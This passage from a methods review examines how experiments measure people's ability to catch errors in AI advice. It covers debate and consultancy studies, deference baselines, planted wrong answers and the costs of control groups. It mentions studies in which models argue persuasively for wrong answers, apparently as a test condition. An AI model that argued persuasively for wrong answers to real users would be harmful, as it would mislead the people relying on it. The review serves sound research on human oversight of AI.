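| Michael and colleagues: 84% accuracy in human debates and 74% in human consultancies | Assigned side and debate | Changes in the participants over several months | Both protocols in the same period |
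| Khan and colleagues: people scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy | No advice, assigned side and debate | Quotations from the story, without any help from arguments | Quotations alone |
| Kenton and colleagues: debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks | No advice, assigned side, self-chosen side and debate | Behaviour specific to AI judges | A small group of human judges |
| Rahman and colleagues: accuracy rose by seven points with debate | Assigned side and debate | Thinking again | A group that answers twice without advice |
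| The October 2026 debate experiments: accuracy rose by about ten points across three debate groups | Assigned side and debate | Thinking again | A group that answers twice without advice |
| Elasky and colleagues: debate helped three of five pairs of AI models | One advisor, with and without a critic | Copying the critic | A critic with a randomly assigned verdict |
| Jain and colleagues: dividing the work scored 91%, and the AI alone 88% | People alone and with several kinds of AI help | Practice | New participants in every round |
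| Bowman and colleagues: people scored 75% on MMLU with a model and 57% without | People alone, the model alone and both together | Selective deference | The model's answer without a conversation |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2: research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers | GPT-4's answer with and without research questions, and a small group without AI | Misleading sources | GPT-4's argument for the opposite answer |
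| Zhang and colleagues: novices with AI outscored experts on three of four tests | Novices with and without AI | Deference to highly accurate models | A much weaker model in the same interface |

Six of the 20 studies mainly need a group that works without AI or advice, which is usually the simplest group to run. Three need only a change of procedure. The debate experiments already assign sides, so they need fewer additions to rule out deference than the medical trials do.

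Adding a group after an experiment has finished is less reliable than including it from the start. The ten people without AI in Study 2 joined separately, so they may have differed from the others in ability or motivation. Researchers who add a group later should randomly assign some of the new participants to one of the original conditions. If those participants score about the same as the original participants in that condition, the new group is more likely to be comparable with the old data.

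### An experiment in which the advice was never wrong

An experiment cannot measure error detection if the advice contains no errors, even with extra groups. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) studied AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and two or three clearly worse ones.

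One group got advice on every decision. The other group saw the message "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Participants in this group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but the software chose the two decisions at random. The message was therefore a kind of sham, since it contained no information about which decisions were hard.

Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's option. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly switched in 53.3% of decisions if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Everyone else switched in 68.1% and 73.4% of decisions, respectively.

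Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately had all the advice recommend a good option so that differences in its quality couldn't explain their results. This was a sensible choice for a study of acceptance, but it meant that someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored perfectly. Because people never had a wrong recommendation to reject, there is no hit rate from which to calculate d′ or c as measures of error detection.

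An exploratory analysis found that the self-rated experts' final accuracy also improved more when the AI sometimes stayed silent (p = 0.036 for the difference between their response and other people's). When advice is never wrong, following more of it cannot lower accuracy, so the finding would look the same if the silences had made these people less careful.

The researchers could fix this without recruiting more participants by having the AI recommend a bad option on one of the last two decisions. Across the whole sample, they could then reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points or more in how often the two groups rejected wrong advice. For the self-rated experts, with about 57 wrong recommendations in each condition, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 points or more.

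### What researchers should report

Five pieces of information would make most oversight experiments much easier to interpret:

- The AI's error rate in the experiment, and its error rate in ordinary use if anyone knows it.
- People's accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong, as separate figures.
- d′ and c, with a note saying which response counts as a hit.
- The deference baseline, next to people's accuracy without advice.
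- What participants believed about the source of the advice and how often it was right.

Raees and Papangelis call for agreement on a shared set of measures. Until then, researchers can publish the counts for all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, so that readers can calculate most of the common measures.

The deference baseline is useful only alongside unaided accuracy, because people who are more accurate than the advice can beat the baseline by ignoring the advice. In the sepsis study, physicians beat the baseline by 24 points, but they would still have beaten it by about 15 points if they had ignored the AI.

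Measures of confidence can't replace the separate accuracy figures. In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers were better at resisting wrong guesses. But their Brier scores, which penalise confidence in wrong answers, were worse (0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others; lower is better). Recchia and colleagues think this is because the others deferred confidently to a model that was usually right. A score that rewards well-placed confidence can therefore favour deference when the AI is accurate enough.

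Before revealing any deception, researchers should ask participants about their beliefs, such as how often the AI seemed to be right and whether anything about it seemed odd. They should also report results with and without the participants who failed these checks. Wolczynski and colleagues excluded 145 of their 600 recruits for failing tests of attention or comprehension or for appearing to be bots. Excluding people who misunderstood an AI makes results easier to interpret, but it also makes the sample less representative, because some real users will misunderstand the AI too.

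### Cost and when fewer groups are enough

Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues paid each person £18.16 to answer four questions, or about £4.54 per judgment. Participants spent less than half of their time on the questions because they also had to complete a tutorial and several tests. Study 2 paid $17.50 per question, and each question included about 20 minutes of online research.

At these rates, five groups with 385 judgments each would cost about £8,700 for short conversations or $34,000 for careful research, before any allowance for repeated judgments. With careful research, a single comparison between 80% and 75% would cost about $19,000 per group, while one between 80% and 50% would cost about $630 per group. Using assigned sides, when they can answer the question, saves far more money than leaving out a control group.

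Many questions need only two or three of the groups:

- To find out whether a new way of presenting arguments helps people catch errors, researchers can compare two assigned-side groups, one with the old format and one with the new.
- To find out whether people can learn anything from an AI's arguments, they can compare an assigned-side group with a no-advice group.
- To decide whether to buy a diagnostic system, a hospital can compare doctors with and without it, and add planted errors using stored cases.

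Researchers don't need a group of people who always defer, because they can calculate that group's score by checking the AI's advice against the answer key. The placebo group is the easiest to leave out when the outcome is accuracy and the expected gain is large. It is worth keeping when researchers measure satisfaction, effort or risk-taking, or when poor advice still helps, as in the sepsis study.

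Debate researchers could replace the placebo and random-answer groups with a group of judges who read a separate argument for each answer. Recchia and colleagues report that this design was the strongest baseline in a 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. These judges see both sides but no replies between debaters, so comparing them with judges who see a full debate tests whether the replies add anything.

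The most common comparison, between no AI and the real AI, is enough to measure how much a particular system changes accuracy on a particular set of cases. A hospital with a stable system and typical patients may not need to know more. The result is much less informative if the hospital updates the system or starts using it on different patients, because doctors who check the AI's answers and doctors who copy them may have scored equally well in the original trial.
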